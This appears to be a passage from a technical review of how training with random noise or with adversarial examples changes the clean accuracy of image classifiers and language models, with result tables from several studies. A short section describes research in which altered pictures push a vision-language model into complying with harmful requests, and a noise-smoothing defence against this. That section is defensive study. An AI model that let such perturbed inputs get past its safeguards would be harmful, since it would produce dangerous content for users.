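Both accuracies rise in every comparison. On CIFAR-100, accuracy also rose by 3 to 4 points on corruptions other than noise. However, the ResNet-50 remains so inaccurate on corrupted photographs that its gain has little practical value.

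The schedule can also improve results when combined with other methods, such as AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each picture. On CIFAR-100, AugMix alone reached 74.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 63.1% on corrupted ones. Adding salt-and-pepper epochs raised these to 75.7% and 63.5%. AugMix is therefore responsible for most of the robustness, which it gained without losing clean accuracy. With three other methods, however, salt-and-pepper epochs lowered the vision transformer's clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

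The trade-off returns when noisy epochs are more frequent. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Noisy epochs in 100 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.3% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 53.7% |
| 33 | 74.0% | 56.1% |
| 50 | 71.7% | 57.7% |
| 100 | 56.6% | 49.3% |

A little noise improves both clean and robust accuracy, more noise increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and constant noise severely lowers clean accuracy. The regularisation explanation predicts this pattern for limited data, although the severe loss under constant noise may also come from the network having to extrapolate to clean pictures.

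The gradient scaling has a similar effect. With Gaussian noise, raising $f$ from 0.4 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 75.1% to 74.4% and raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 52.5% to 54.9%. Without any scaling, the figures were 72.4% and 56.9%. The schedule therefore protects clean accuracy in large part by limiting the influence of the noise. Clean accuracy held up better with salt-and-pepper noise. At $f=2$, it was still 74.7%, and accuracy on corrupted pictures was 52.3%, both higher than after training without noise.

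Wiemann and colleagues suggest that the noisy epochs also push the network out of narrow valleys in the loss, while the clean epochs stop it from forgetting fine detail. Of the seven schedules they compared, including constant noise and gradually declining noise, alternation gave the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy pictures. But they used salt-and-pepper noise that replaced 65% of pixels, and constant noise is a weak baseline at that level. Comparing alternation with weak noise in every batch, its strength tuned equally carefully, would better test whether alternation itself matters.

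Shared normalisation statistics may also contribute to the loss. Clean accuracy drops sharply when a noisy phase begins and then recovers. In a network with batch normalisation, the running averages shift towards those of noisy images during this phase, which could cause some of the drop. Keeping separate statistics for the noisy epochs might reduce the drop.

The comparison with ordinary training is fair in computation, since both use the same number of epochs and the scaling adds almost no work. The tuning is slightly less fair. The researchers tuned the learning rate for every method, but they chose the frequency of noisy epochs for its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, the benchmark on which they then report a gain of 0.8 points. The clean accuracies there have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points. Two experiments with apparently the same Gaussian setting also gave different results on corrupted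 pictures, 52.5% and 53.7%. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than any single difference. None of the tests included adversarial attacks.

### Pulling noisy pictures towards their class

Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, change what the network must do with a noisy picture. They work with its features, the activations just before the final classification layer. For each class $c$, they calculate a centre $m_c$ from clean pictures only. A noisy picture with features $\tilde q$ then adds the penalty

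$$\big[\max(0,\;\|m_c-\tilde q\|-\delta)\big]^2$$

The penalty is zero within a distance $\delta$ of the class centre, so noisy images have to join the right cluster but need not match their own clean versions. The same penalty applies to clean images, and another term pushes the class centres away from the decision boundaries. The usual classification loss applies only to clean images.

They trained a ResNet-18 with noise of $\sigma=0.06$ on CIFAR-10 and $\sigma=0.15$ on SVHN, and tested it on noise of about the same strength. The table also includes stability training, which pulls each noisy image's features towards those of its own clean version.

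| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | SVHN, clean | SVHN, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 64.9% | 95.7% | 66.4% |
| Clean and noisy pictures | 91.5% | 90.1% | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Stability training | 91.1% | 89.1% | 96.0% | 91.5% |
| Class alignment | 92.7% | 91.2% | 96.1% | 92.5% |
| Class terms without noise | 94.0% | – | 96.6% | – |

Class alignment removed the loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and produced a small gain on SVHN. The training loss was also smoother, curving less around most test pictures than after ordinary training or training on clean and noisy pictures, so the effective regularisation was stronger.

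The last row suggests a different reading. The terms that tighten and separate the classes raise clean accuracy even without noise. If the experiments used the same training settings, adding noise to this method lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on SVHN. Adding noisy pictures to ordinary training lowers it by almost the same amounts, 1.3 and 0.4 points. Class alignment would then be a better way to train a classifier with or without noise, and its gains would offset the loss from noise without preventing it.

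Nguyen and colleagues also tested class alignment using a set of 1,897 photographs of dry, wet and icy roads. It raised accuracy under strong noise from 59% to 96%, and clean accuracy from 96.8% to 97.4%, a difference of two test pictures. The method processes a clean and a noisy version of every picture, so it takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary training. As with the alternating schedule, the tests covered noise and other random damage but no adversarial attacks.

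### Combining an accurate classifier with a robust one

Another approach leaves the training objectives alone and combines two finished networks. In 2024, Bai and colleagues introduced MixedNUTS, which averages the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier $g$ and a robust classifier $h$:

$$\alpha\,h(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(x)$$

Suppose $h$ gives its preferred class a lead of $m$ over every other class. Even if an attack makes $g$ completely certain of a wrong answer, it cannot change the combined prediction as long as

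$$m>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, the ordinary classifier cannot change the prediction when the robust classifier's top class leads by more than 0.67. When the lead is smaller, the ordinary classifier can correct the robust one.

This works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS transforms the robust classifier's scores to widen that difference before averaging. The transformation has only three adjustable parameters, and neither network needs retraining.

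On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues report that combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points over the robust classifier alone, while robust accuracy fell by 0.9 points. They used strong attacks designed for the combined system, so the result does not depend on an attacker who ignores one of the networks. The comparison does not hold computation equal, because the combined system runs both networks for every prediction and the ordinary one can be larger or have more training data. The robust network on its own is still less accurate on clean data, but the combined system shows that most of that loss was not necessary for its level of robustness.

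## How large the loss is in measured systems

Training an image classifier on moderate random noise usually lowers its clean accuracy by zero to two percentage points. Adversarial training lowers it by about 4 to 14 points on average compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture, and by 8 to 30 points compared with the best ordinary classifiers. There are far fewer measurements for language models, and the results range from losses of several points to gains.

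### Random noise in the training pictures

The most recent systematic measurements come from the CIFAR-10 experiment at the German Aerospace Center. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues corrupted between 5% and 100% of the training images with salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian noise or blur, each at three strengths. The strongest salt-and-pepper noise, on one pixel in five, lowered clean accuracy by the familiar two points. With noise on one pixel in twenty, clean accuracy was around 92%, a loss of about one point.

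The results for Gaussian noise appear only in plots, without printed accuracies. At σ = 0.1, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, clean accuracy stayed fairly level however many training pictures were noisy. At σ = 0.3 and 0.5 it declined, mostly when a large share of the pictures had noise. Most of the improvement on noisy test pictures appeared with noise in only 5% of the training set.

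Losses this small are hard to separate from the effects of routine training choices. All the noise experiments ran for 100 epochs. Training the ordinary network for 200 epochs raised its accuracy by 1.3 points, from 92.9% to 94.2%. A noise-trained network might also improve with longer training, so the one- and two-point losses could be larger or smaller at a different training length.

Blur lowered clean accuracy much more. Accuracy again stayed around 92% at the mildest setting, but at the two stronger settings it dropped "around 20%" as the share of blurred pictures grew. (The wording leaves it unclear whether this means percentage points.) Blur changes a given picture the same way every time, so it is not injected noise. It removes fine detail, and a network that trains only on blurred pictures has little chance to learn from that detail. Random noise leaves some of the detail visible,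 and fresh draws reveal different parts of it.

### Tuned noise on ImageNet

An older experiment found almost no loss on larger photographs. Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and continued training it with Gaussian noise on half of each batch. Of the several noise levels they tried, σ = 0.5 gave the best results on corrupted pictures.

| Training | Clean accuracy | All corruptions | Corruptions other than noise |
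|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |

The loss at σ = 0.5 is 0.2 percentage points, or about 100 of the 50,000 validation images. In the same paper's adversarial tests, the ordinary network scored 75.2% on clean images and the noise-trained one 75.3%, so it is uncertain whether training with noise lowers or raises clean accuracy.

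Three features of the experiment protect clean accuracy from noise with σ = 0.5. The network began with weights that already worked well on clean pictures, and training included clean pictures throughout. ImageNet photographs are also large enough for shapes to remain recognisable under noise that would obscure them in a CIFAR-10 picture. When Cohen and colleagues trained the same architecture with noise of the same σ and also voted over noisy copies at prediction, clean accuracy was only 57%.

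Rusak and colleagues also trained a second network to generate the noise that fooled the classifier most. The generator could vary how the noise values were distributed, but had to draw each pixel's noise independently. Training against it left clean accuracy at 76.0% and raised accuracy on corrupted pictures to 51.1%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another group had 60.5% clean accuracy, almost 15 points below the ordinary network, but it resisted attacks much better. When an adversary could change each colour value by 0.001, it classified 58.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 28.1% for the network trained on Gaussian noise and 18.1% for the ordinary one.

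### A sweep of noise levels with mixup

Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, tested noise alone and combined with mixup. On CIFAR-10, noise alone lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.6% to 94.4% and raised its accuracy on test images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 from 56.3% to 71.2%.

Their CIFAR-100 results for noise alone are inconsistent. In the main comparison, clean accuracy falls from 76.9% to 76.1%, but in a later one with the same baseline it rises to 78.1%. The main comparison adds noise to the input pictures, while the later one may also add it to hidden layers, which could explain the difference. The effect is about one percentage point, and whether it is a gain or a loss depends on the details of the experiment.

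In the full method, the network averages the activations of two pictures at a randomly chosen layer, along with their labels. It then adds Gaussian noise to the averaged activations and also multiplies them by random factors close to 1. The researchers varied the strength of both kinds of noise in a wide residual network on CIFAR-100:

| Additive noise σ | Multiplicative noise σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest test noise |
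|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79.7% | 23.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 81.0% | 36.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 80.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 80.3% | 66.4% |

Adding weak noise to mixup raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Stronger noise raised it by only about half as much, but nearly tripled accuracy on very noisy images. Regularisation produces this pattern when data are limited.

On CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network has less room to improve, adding noise to mixup lowered clean accuracy from 95.7% to 95.4%. In a small vision transformer, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 0.6, depending on how strongly the method mixed the images. Lim and colleagues also list a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 78.9% for an earlier method called noisy mixup, which would be a loss of almost 16 points. But every number in that row matches the corresponding CIFAR-100 number, so the row is almost certainly a copying error.

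### Adversarial training across 186 models

The effects of adversarial training are much better documented, because researchers submit their models to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack and publishes its clean and robust accuracy. Bunzel compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. In the table, positive numbers are losses in percentage points, averaged over the models in each row.

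| Data and perturbation limit | Models | Loss against same or similar architecture | Loss against median ordinary model | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 17.5 | 24.3 | 29.5 |

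The two CIFAR-10 rows show the effect of a stronger adversary. A change of 8/255 to every colour value has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the limit in the first row. The loss compared with similar architectures is about twice as large. Both adversarial changes are shorter than Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, which has a length of about 5.5, yet Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that training on this noise had little effect on clean accuracy.

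The models with these losses were much more robust than ordinary networks. Their average accuracy under attack ranged from 32% on CIFAR-100 to 76% on CIFAR-10 with the weaker adversary. Ordinary networks score close to zero under attacks of 8/255.

The average loss also overstates the loss from the best methods. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 lose 5.9 points on average against the best ordinary model, about half the average for all 98. In the other three rows, the ten most robust models lose less than the average too. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models has also risen, from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year covered.

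### Why the baseline changes the answer

Robust ImageNet models lose an average of 8.5 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary classifiers of the same architecture, and 17.9 points compared with the most accurate ordinary classifier, which gets 91.0% of pictures right. Someone choosing between the most accurate system and a robust one needs the larger figure. The same-architecture comparison is better for testing explanations of the trade-off, because it leaves out most differences in design.

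The median is a less useful baseline than it seems because it depends on which models people happened to submit. The ImageNet list contains 105 ordinary models with accuracies from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the low end includes models trained on only one or a few examples per class. Each CIFAR list contains only about 20 models. Using the best ordinary model available in each robust model's publication year hardly changes the results, because the leading CIFAR classifiers date from 2019 and 2020.

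Even the comparison by architecture is often approximate. Bunzel found an ordinary accuracy for exactly the same architecture in only 90 cases. In another 94 cases he used a proxy, meaning a related architecture with a published accuracy, and for two models he found neither. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but most of the CIFAR matches are proxies. Using only exact matches gives these average losses:

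| Data and perturbation limit | Exact matches | Average loss, exact matches only | Average loss, with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 41 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 10 | 14.0 | 17.5 |

One common proxy probably makes losses of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 look too small. Many robust models use WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, each 16 times the standard width. Its proxy is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.3% clean accuracy. WideResNet-28-10, also much smaller than WideResNet-70-16, reaches 96.0%. The most robust model in the first row has 95.5% clean accuracy, which is 0.2 points above its proxy but 0.5 points below WideResNet-28-10.

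The CIFAR-100 figures seem to contain an outright error in the other direction. The most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would then be 95.34%, exactly that of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier data set. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss only 5.6 points. Other CIFAR-100 models with the same proxy may have the same problem, so the average loss of 17.5 points is probably too high. The 14.0 from exact matches is safer, though it comes from ten models.

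Even networks with the same architecture can differ in training. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models at 8/255 used extra data, while their ordinary counterparts generally did not. For many ordinary ImageNet networks, Bunzel took the accuracy from the original training recipe, although improved recipes exist. Both differences make the loss from robust training look smaller. They may also explain why one robust ImageNet model scores 0.4 points above its ordinary counterpart.

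The tables in *VanillaBench* are more reliable than the captions under its first two charts. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%. The tables match the accuracies the paper reports for individual models.

### Noise in language-model fine-tuning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Small amounts of noise can be added to these numbers but not to the words themselves. NEFTune (Jain and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the embeddings while a model trains on example answers. Its aim is to improve the model's answers, and robustness is at most a side benefit.

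*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared NEFTune with plain fine-tuning on two creative-writing tasks. In WritingPrompts the model writes a story from a short prompt, and in BookMIA it continues a passage from a book. Two other language models graded the results from 0 to 100. The last column gives the plainly fine-tuned model's scores with noise added only at prediction.

| Model and task | Plain fine-tuning | NEFTune | Plain, with noise at prediction |
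|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WritingPrompts | 43.7 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BookMIA | 38.9 | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WritingPrompts | 41.7 | 46.7 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BookMIA | 37.2 | 38.9 | 33.9 |

Noise during training raised the grades by 1.7 to 5.0 points, while noise at prediction lowered them by 3.2 to 6.5. The two kinds of noise also differed in what they perturbed. The noise at prediction affected only special tokens, which mark the structure of the prompt and carry none of its content, so the size of the loss is striking.

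As with smoothed image classifiers, noise at prediction is much less harmful to a model that has trained on it. Xu and colleagues' own method trains a model on several good answers to each prompt, with fresh noise on the special tokens every time. Compared with training on the same answers without noise, this raised the grades by 2.2 to 3.6 points when the model wrote without noise. Keeping the noise on at prediction raised them by at least another 2 points.

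On eight mathematics and programming tests, NEFTune beat plain fine-tuning on seven and matched it on the eighth. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the score rose from 76.6% to 78.2%. But a problem counts as solved in these tests if any of 64 answers is correct, or any of 256 for programming. Noise could raise such a score by making the answers more varied, even if each answer became slightly less likely to be right. Some of the tests are also very small. A rise from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, means three more problems out of 30.

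These results are compatible with the regularisation explanation. The creative-writing models were trained on only 10,000 prompts, which is little data for a network with seven or eight billion weights, so a penalty that reduces variance could easily help. The gains show that embedding noise need not harm ordinary performance. However, Xu and colleagues did not measure the models' resistance to perturbed inputs, and they tested noise only on models of this size.

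### Smoothing a language model that detects intrusions

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied randomised smoothing to two language models, each with eight billion weights, that classify network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. The input is a written description of the traffic's features, such as packet counts and port numbers. An attacker can directly set only some of these features, 14 of the 25 in the CIC-IDS-2018 data set.

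Li fine-tuned the models on one clean and two noisy copies of each example, with noise of σ = 0.25 on only the features that an attacker controls. At prediction, the models voted over 200 copies with noise on the same features. Accuracy was about 84% for a model without noise in training or prediction. With smoothing it was:

| Model | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 82% | 81% | 78% |
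| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 81% | 74% |

The loss is thus about 2 to 5 points at the weakest noise and 6 to 10 at the strongest. With only 160 test examples, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about three points, so the smaller losses could be due to chance. Li gives only one approximate figure for ordinary accuracy and none for the other two data sets in the study.

Li compares the methods by certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05, which is not a measure of clean accuracy because it also falls when the system gives no answer. The comparison therefore does not show that noise on every feature is far more harmful to clean accuracy, although it seems to at first.

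| Data and model | Noise on controllable features | Noise on all features, trained on controllable ones | Noise on all features in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 76% | 4% | 57% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 68% | 22% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 82% | 33% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B | 4% | 5% | 67% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | 10% | 9% | 60% |

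For LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, adding noise to all features at prediction cuts certified accuracy from 76% to 4%, but this model was trained with noise on all but 11 features. Training it with noise on every feature raises certified accuracy to 57%, so most of the 72-point drop came from the mismatch between training and prediction. In three of the six comparisons where the training and prediction noise match, noise on all features does much better than noise on only some.

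The poor results for controllable features on RT-IoT2022 also came mostly from the training. With four noisy copies of each training example instead of two, certified accuracy rose to 76% for LLaMA3-8B and 69% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 58% and 52% for full-feature noise with the same number of copies. But on CIC-IDS-2018, the extra copies lowered LLaMA3-8B's smoothed accuracy from 82% to 74%. Li fine-tuned each model only once per setting, so some of this variation may be random.

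The study does not establish that limiting noise to features an attacker can change generally preserves more accuracy. When Li took the models trained on full-feature noise and smoothed them over randomly chosen features, average certified accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for the same number of controllable features. Limiting the noise still makes sense, because no guarantee is needed against changes that nobody can make.

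### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and an adversary can alter a picture to make a model comply with a harmful request. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to pictures shown to the openly available model LLaVA 1.6. A second model judged whether most of the answers were harmful.

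Seferis and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their experiment cannot show how the noise affects ordinary answers. A model that could no longer recognise the picture might still refuse every harmful request and receive a large guaranteed radius. They would also have to ask ordinary questions about clean and noisy pictures and compare the answers to measure the loss. None of these language-model experiments measures the loss from adversarial training either.

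### Comparable losses side by side

The table below includes only results where classification accuracy was compared with that of an ordinary model of the same architecture. The adversarial figures are Bunzel's averages over exact matches, while the others come from single experiments. The intrusion-detection figure reflects noise added during both training and prediction. One row repeats the result for Nguyen and colleagues' network, trained on clean and noisy pictures, to show a noise level at which the loss on CIFAR-10 was small. A negative loss means clean accuracy rose.

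| Perturbation | Data and model | Clean-accuracy loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5, half of each batch | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian noise, input and possibly hidden layers | CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 0.8 or −1.2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.06, with clean copies | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 5% of pixels | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | about 1 |
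| Salt-and-pepper noise, 20% of pixels | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | about 2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25, on 14 of 25 features | CIC-IDS-2018, 8-billion-weight language models | about 2 to 5 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean length 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 9 models | 4.0 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per colour value | CIFAR-10, 41 models | 7.9 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 per colour value | ImageNet, 30 models | 8.5 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per colour value | CIFAR-100, 10 models | 14.0 |

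## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Any of the five explanations could account for a loss of one or two points of clean accuracy under random noise, so the size of a loss is poor evidence of its cause. The explanations differ more in how the loss should change when researchers alter one part of training. The table gives the predictions for a network trained with noise.

| Test | Sensitivity penalty | Random training steps | Conflict in the data | Too few examples or weights | Wrong objective |
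|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the noise with its average penalty | Loss remains | Loss disappears | Loss remains | Loss probably remains | Loss remains |
| Compare clean training and test accuracy | Both fall, unless a flat function fits every example | Both fall slightly | Both fall, unless the network memorises | Examples: only test accuracy falls. Weights: both fall | Both fall if noise carries examples into other classes |
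| Add data | Loss grows, then levels off | Little change | Loss levels off above zero | Examples: loss shrinks towards zero. Weights: it does not | Loss levels off above zero |
| Enlarge the network | Loss shrinks if a flatter fit becomes possible | Unclear | Loss remains | Weights: loss shrinks. Examples: little change | Loss remains |
| Finish training on clean inputs | Accuracy recovers, robustness fades | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers only as robustness fades | Weights: accuracy recovers, robustness fades. Examples: unclear | Accuracy recovers |
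| Vary σ | Loss starts in proportion to σ⁴ if data are plentiful | Loss starts in proportion to σ² | Loss is small until noise hides useful features | No fixed pattern | Same as the penalty |
| Change the noise's direction at equal variance | Loss is largest where the accurate function is steep | Some loss even in irrelevant directions | Loss only in directions that separate classes | Depends on what the examples leave undetermined | Loss only towards other classes |

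The columns for the penalty and the objective are similar because, under noise, the two explanations describe largely the same effect.

### Why the predictions differ

Replacing the injected noise with a penalty equal to its average effect removes the randomness but still pushes the network to be less sensitive. The loss of clean accuracy should therefore disappear only if the randomness of the training steps causes it. Camuto and colleagues ran versions of this test and got mixed results. Averaging each training step over several noisy copies of a picture is a cleaner test, because it reduces only the randomness.

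Fort, Brock and colleagues ran this version of the test with random crops and flips in place of noise (*Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, 2021). They tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each setting. On CIFAR-100, 16 copies per picture gave 74.3% accuracy and one copy gave 74.1%. On ImageNet, eight copies gave 78.4% and one gave 77.9%. If noise behaves like crops and flips, random steps account for only a few tenths of a point in a well-tuned network.

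Training on more data can help show whether the loss of clean accuracy comes from the regularisation penalty imposed by noise or from a shortage of examples. The loss should grow if the penalty is responsible, because a fixed amount of noise does more harm when data are plentiful, and shrink if the network lacked examples. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, the loss from adversarial training shrank with more data, which suggests a shortage of examples. The same may not hold for random noise.

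Enlarging the network is a less informative test, because a smaller loss of clean accuracy would be consistent with both a shortage of weights and the regularisation penalty. The result is useful only if the loss stays the same, which would be evidence against a shortage of weights.

Varying σ can separate the effect of the penalty from that of random steps. Random steps reduce accuracy by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient noise, and for small σ that variance is proportional to σ². Suppose noise with σ = 0.2 lowers accuracy by 2 points. At σ = 0.1, the loss should be about 0.1 points if the penalty causes it and 0.5 points if random steps do. Measuring such a small difference takes many training runs. Halving the learning rate is a second check, since it should roughly halve the loss from random steps without changing the loss from the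 penalty.

In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026), a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly rescaled inputs kept its clean accuracy under weak noise and lost it steadily under stronger noise. That fits the penalty, but a measured curve can start flat for other reasons. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) finds that augmentation mostly reduces variance and adds noticeable bias only at unrealistic strengths. The model in that study cannot represent the true function exactly, so its bias is already large and a small increase makes no visible difference.

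The loss of clean accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise follows neither the σ⁴ rule nor the σ² rule. Going from 5% to 20% of pixels quadruples the mean squared change to a picture, so the loss should grow sixteenfold under the σ⁴ rule and fourfold under the σ² rule. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that it only doubled, from about one point to about two, and in preliminary runs with 40% of pixels it grew only slightly more. The penalty can produce this pattern if the noise is already strong enough to have suppressed the most fragile features, because more noise then adds little to the loss. A fixed loss that appears with any amount of noise, such as one caused by a shift in normalisation statistics, would produce a similar pattern.

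The direction test is the most specific to the penalty. In the earlier linear model, whose output is the sum of two inputs with variances of 1 and 0.01, noise of variance 0.02 raises the clean error by 0.0004 when added to the first input and by 0.0044 when added to the second. If the noise were added to a third input that had no bearing on the output, the penalty would do no harm, but random steps still could, because they disturb that input's weight as long as the model makes errors. Jacobsen and colleagues compared noise in different directions, but they gave each kind its own best variance, so their results do not isolate the effect of direction.

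### Finishing on clean inputs

If noise keeps a network from reaching the most accurate solution, removing the noise late in training should let the network get closer. In *Data Augmentation Revisited*, He, Xie and colleagues (2019) tried this with strong augmentation methods, including mixup. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs with mixup, then for 50 epochs with only crops and flips. Accuracy rose from 78.95% to 80.85%, and the training loss on clean images fell from 0.098 to 0.0024.

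Mixup had already raised accuracy above the 75.8% from ordinary training, so the experiment began with a gain. The result still suggests that a regulariser can reduce variance and add bias in the same run, and that a clean finish can remove some of the bias while keeping most of the benefit. With another method, AutoAugment, the clean finish added 0.8 points even though the clean training loss was already slightly lower than after ordinary training, so a poor fit to the clean training pictures is not the whole explanation.

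If a network trained first with noise and then on clean pictures regains its accuracy and keeps its robustness, the data cannot have forced the loss of accuracy. He and colleagues did not measure robustness, so their results cannot settle this. Wiemann and colleagues tested such a schedule on CIFAR-100 and found that it lost its robustness benefit late in training. Both the penalty and a conflict in the data predict this result.

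Finishing training on clean images also updates the running averages in normalisation layers to match those images, which could raise accuracy even if the weights stayed the same. Researchers can check this by first recalculating the averages on clean images with the weights frozen. If accuracy does not recover after the clean epochs, the injected noise could still have caused the loss. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) concludes that augmentation mainly affects the early stages of training and matters little near convergence, so noise may leave effects that a few clean epochs cannot undo.

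### Do robust networks fit their training data?

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, report underfitting in ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 against adversarial perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε:

| ε | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.7 points |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.5 points |
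| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.4 points |

At ε = 1, robust training lowers training accuracy by 14.0 points and test accuracy by 13.6 points compared with ordinary training, so the gap between the two hardly changes. What the robust networks learn therefore carries over to new images about as well as what ordinary networks learn, but they fit fewer of the training images.

Sanyal and colleagues link part of this to examples that a network can fit only by memorising them. Some CIFAR-10 and MNIST training pictures have wrong labels. Ordinary training fitted those labels, while adversarial training and TRADES fitted none of the wrong labels that the researchers identified. Fitting a wrong label makes a network vulnerable, because an adversary can move a nearby, correctly labelled picture towards the mislabelled one until the prediction changes.

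Robust training also fails to learn correctly labelled but unusual pictures, such as a rare kind of cat. This lowers test accuracy because the test set contains similar pictures. Sanyal and colleagues measured how unusual a training picture is by its self-influence, which is how much the chance of classifying it correctly falls when it is left out of training. Pictures that only the adversarially trained network got wrong had higher self-influence than is typical for their class. They also show pairs of nearly identical training and test pictures that the robust network misclassified and the ordinary one did not. They picked these pairs by hand, so the pairs illustrate the mechanism but don't show how much it lowers accuracy.

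Robust training does not prevent all memorisation. In another experiment, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images. About 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong, since a random label is correct about one time in ten. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training examples, of which 994 had random labels, so it fitted about seven eighths of the wrong labels.

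Underfitting also appears in text classifiers. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained networks to judge whether film reviews were positive when an adversary could replace any word with a similar one. Their robust convolutional network classified 81% of clean test reviews correctly, compared with 89% for the ordinary one. Even on clean training reviews, the robust network's accuracy was only 86%, lower than the ordinary network's on test reviews.

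Making the robust network deeper or wider did not stop the underfitting, which is evidence against a shortage of weights as the cause. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. Their method minimises an upper bound on the loss that any combination of substitutions could cause. If the bound is loose, training penalises the network for attacks that cannot happen, so the objective may cause part of the eight-point drop in accuracy.

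### Networks that fit everything and still lose accuracy

Underfitting cannot explain the loss of clean accuracy in other adversarially trained networks, which fit their training data almost perfectly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. It reached over 99% clean training accuracy but only 57% clean test accuracy, nearly 20 points below ordinary networks of similar size. A larger network reached 100% in training and about 59% on the test set.

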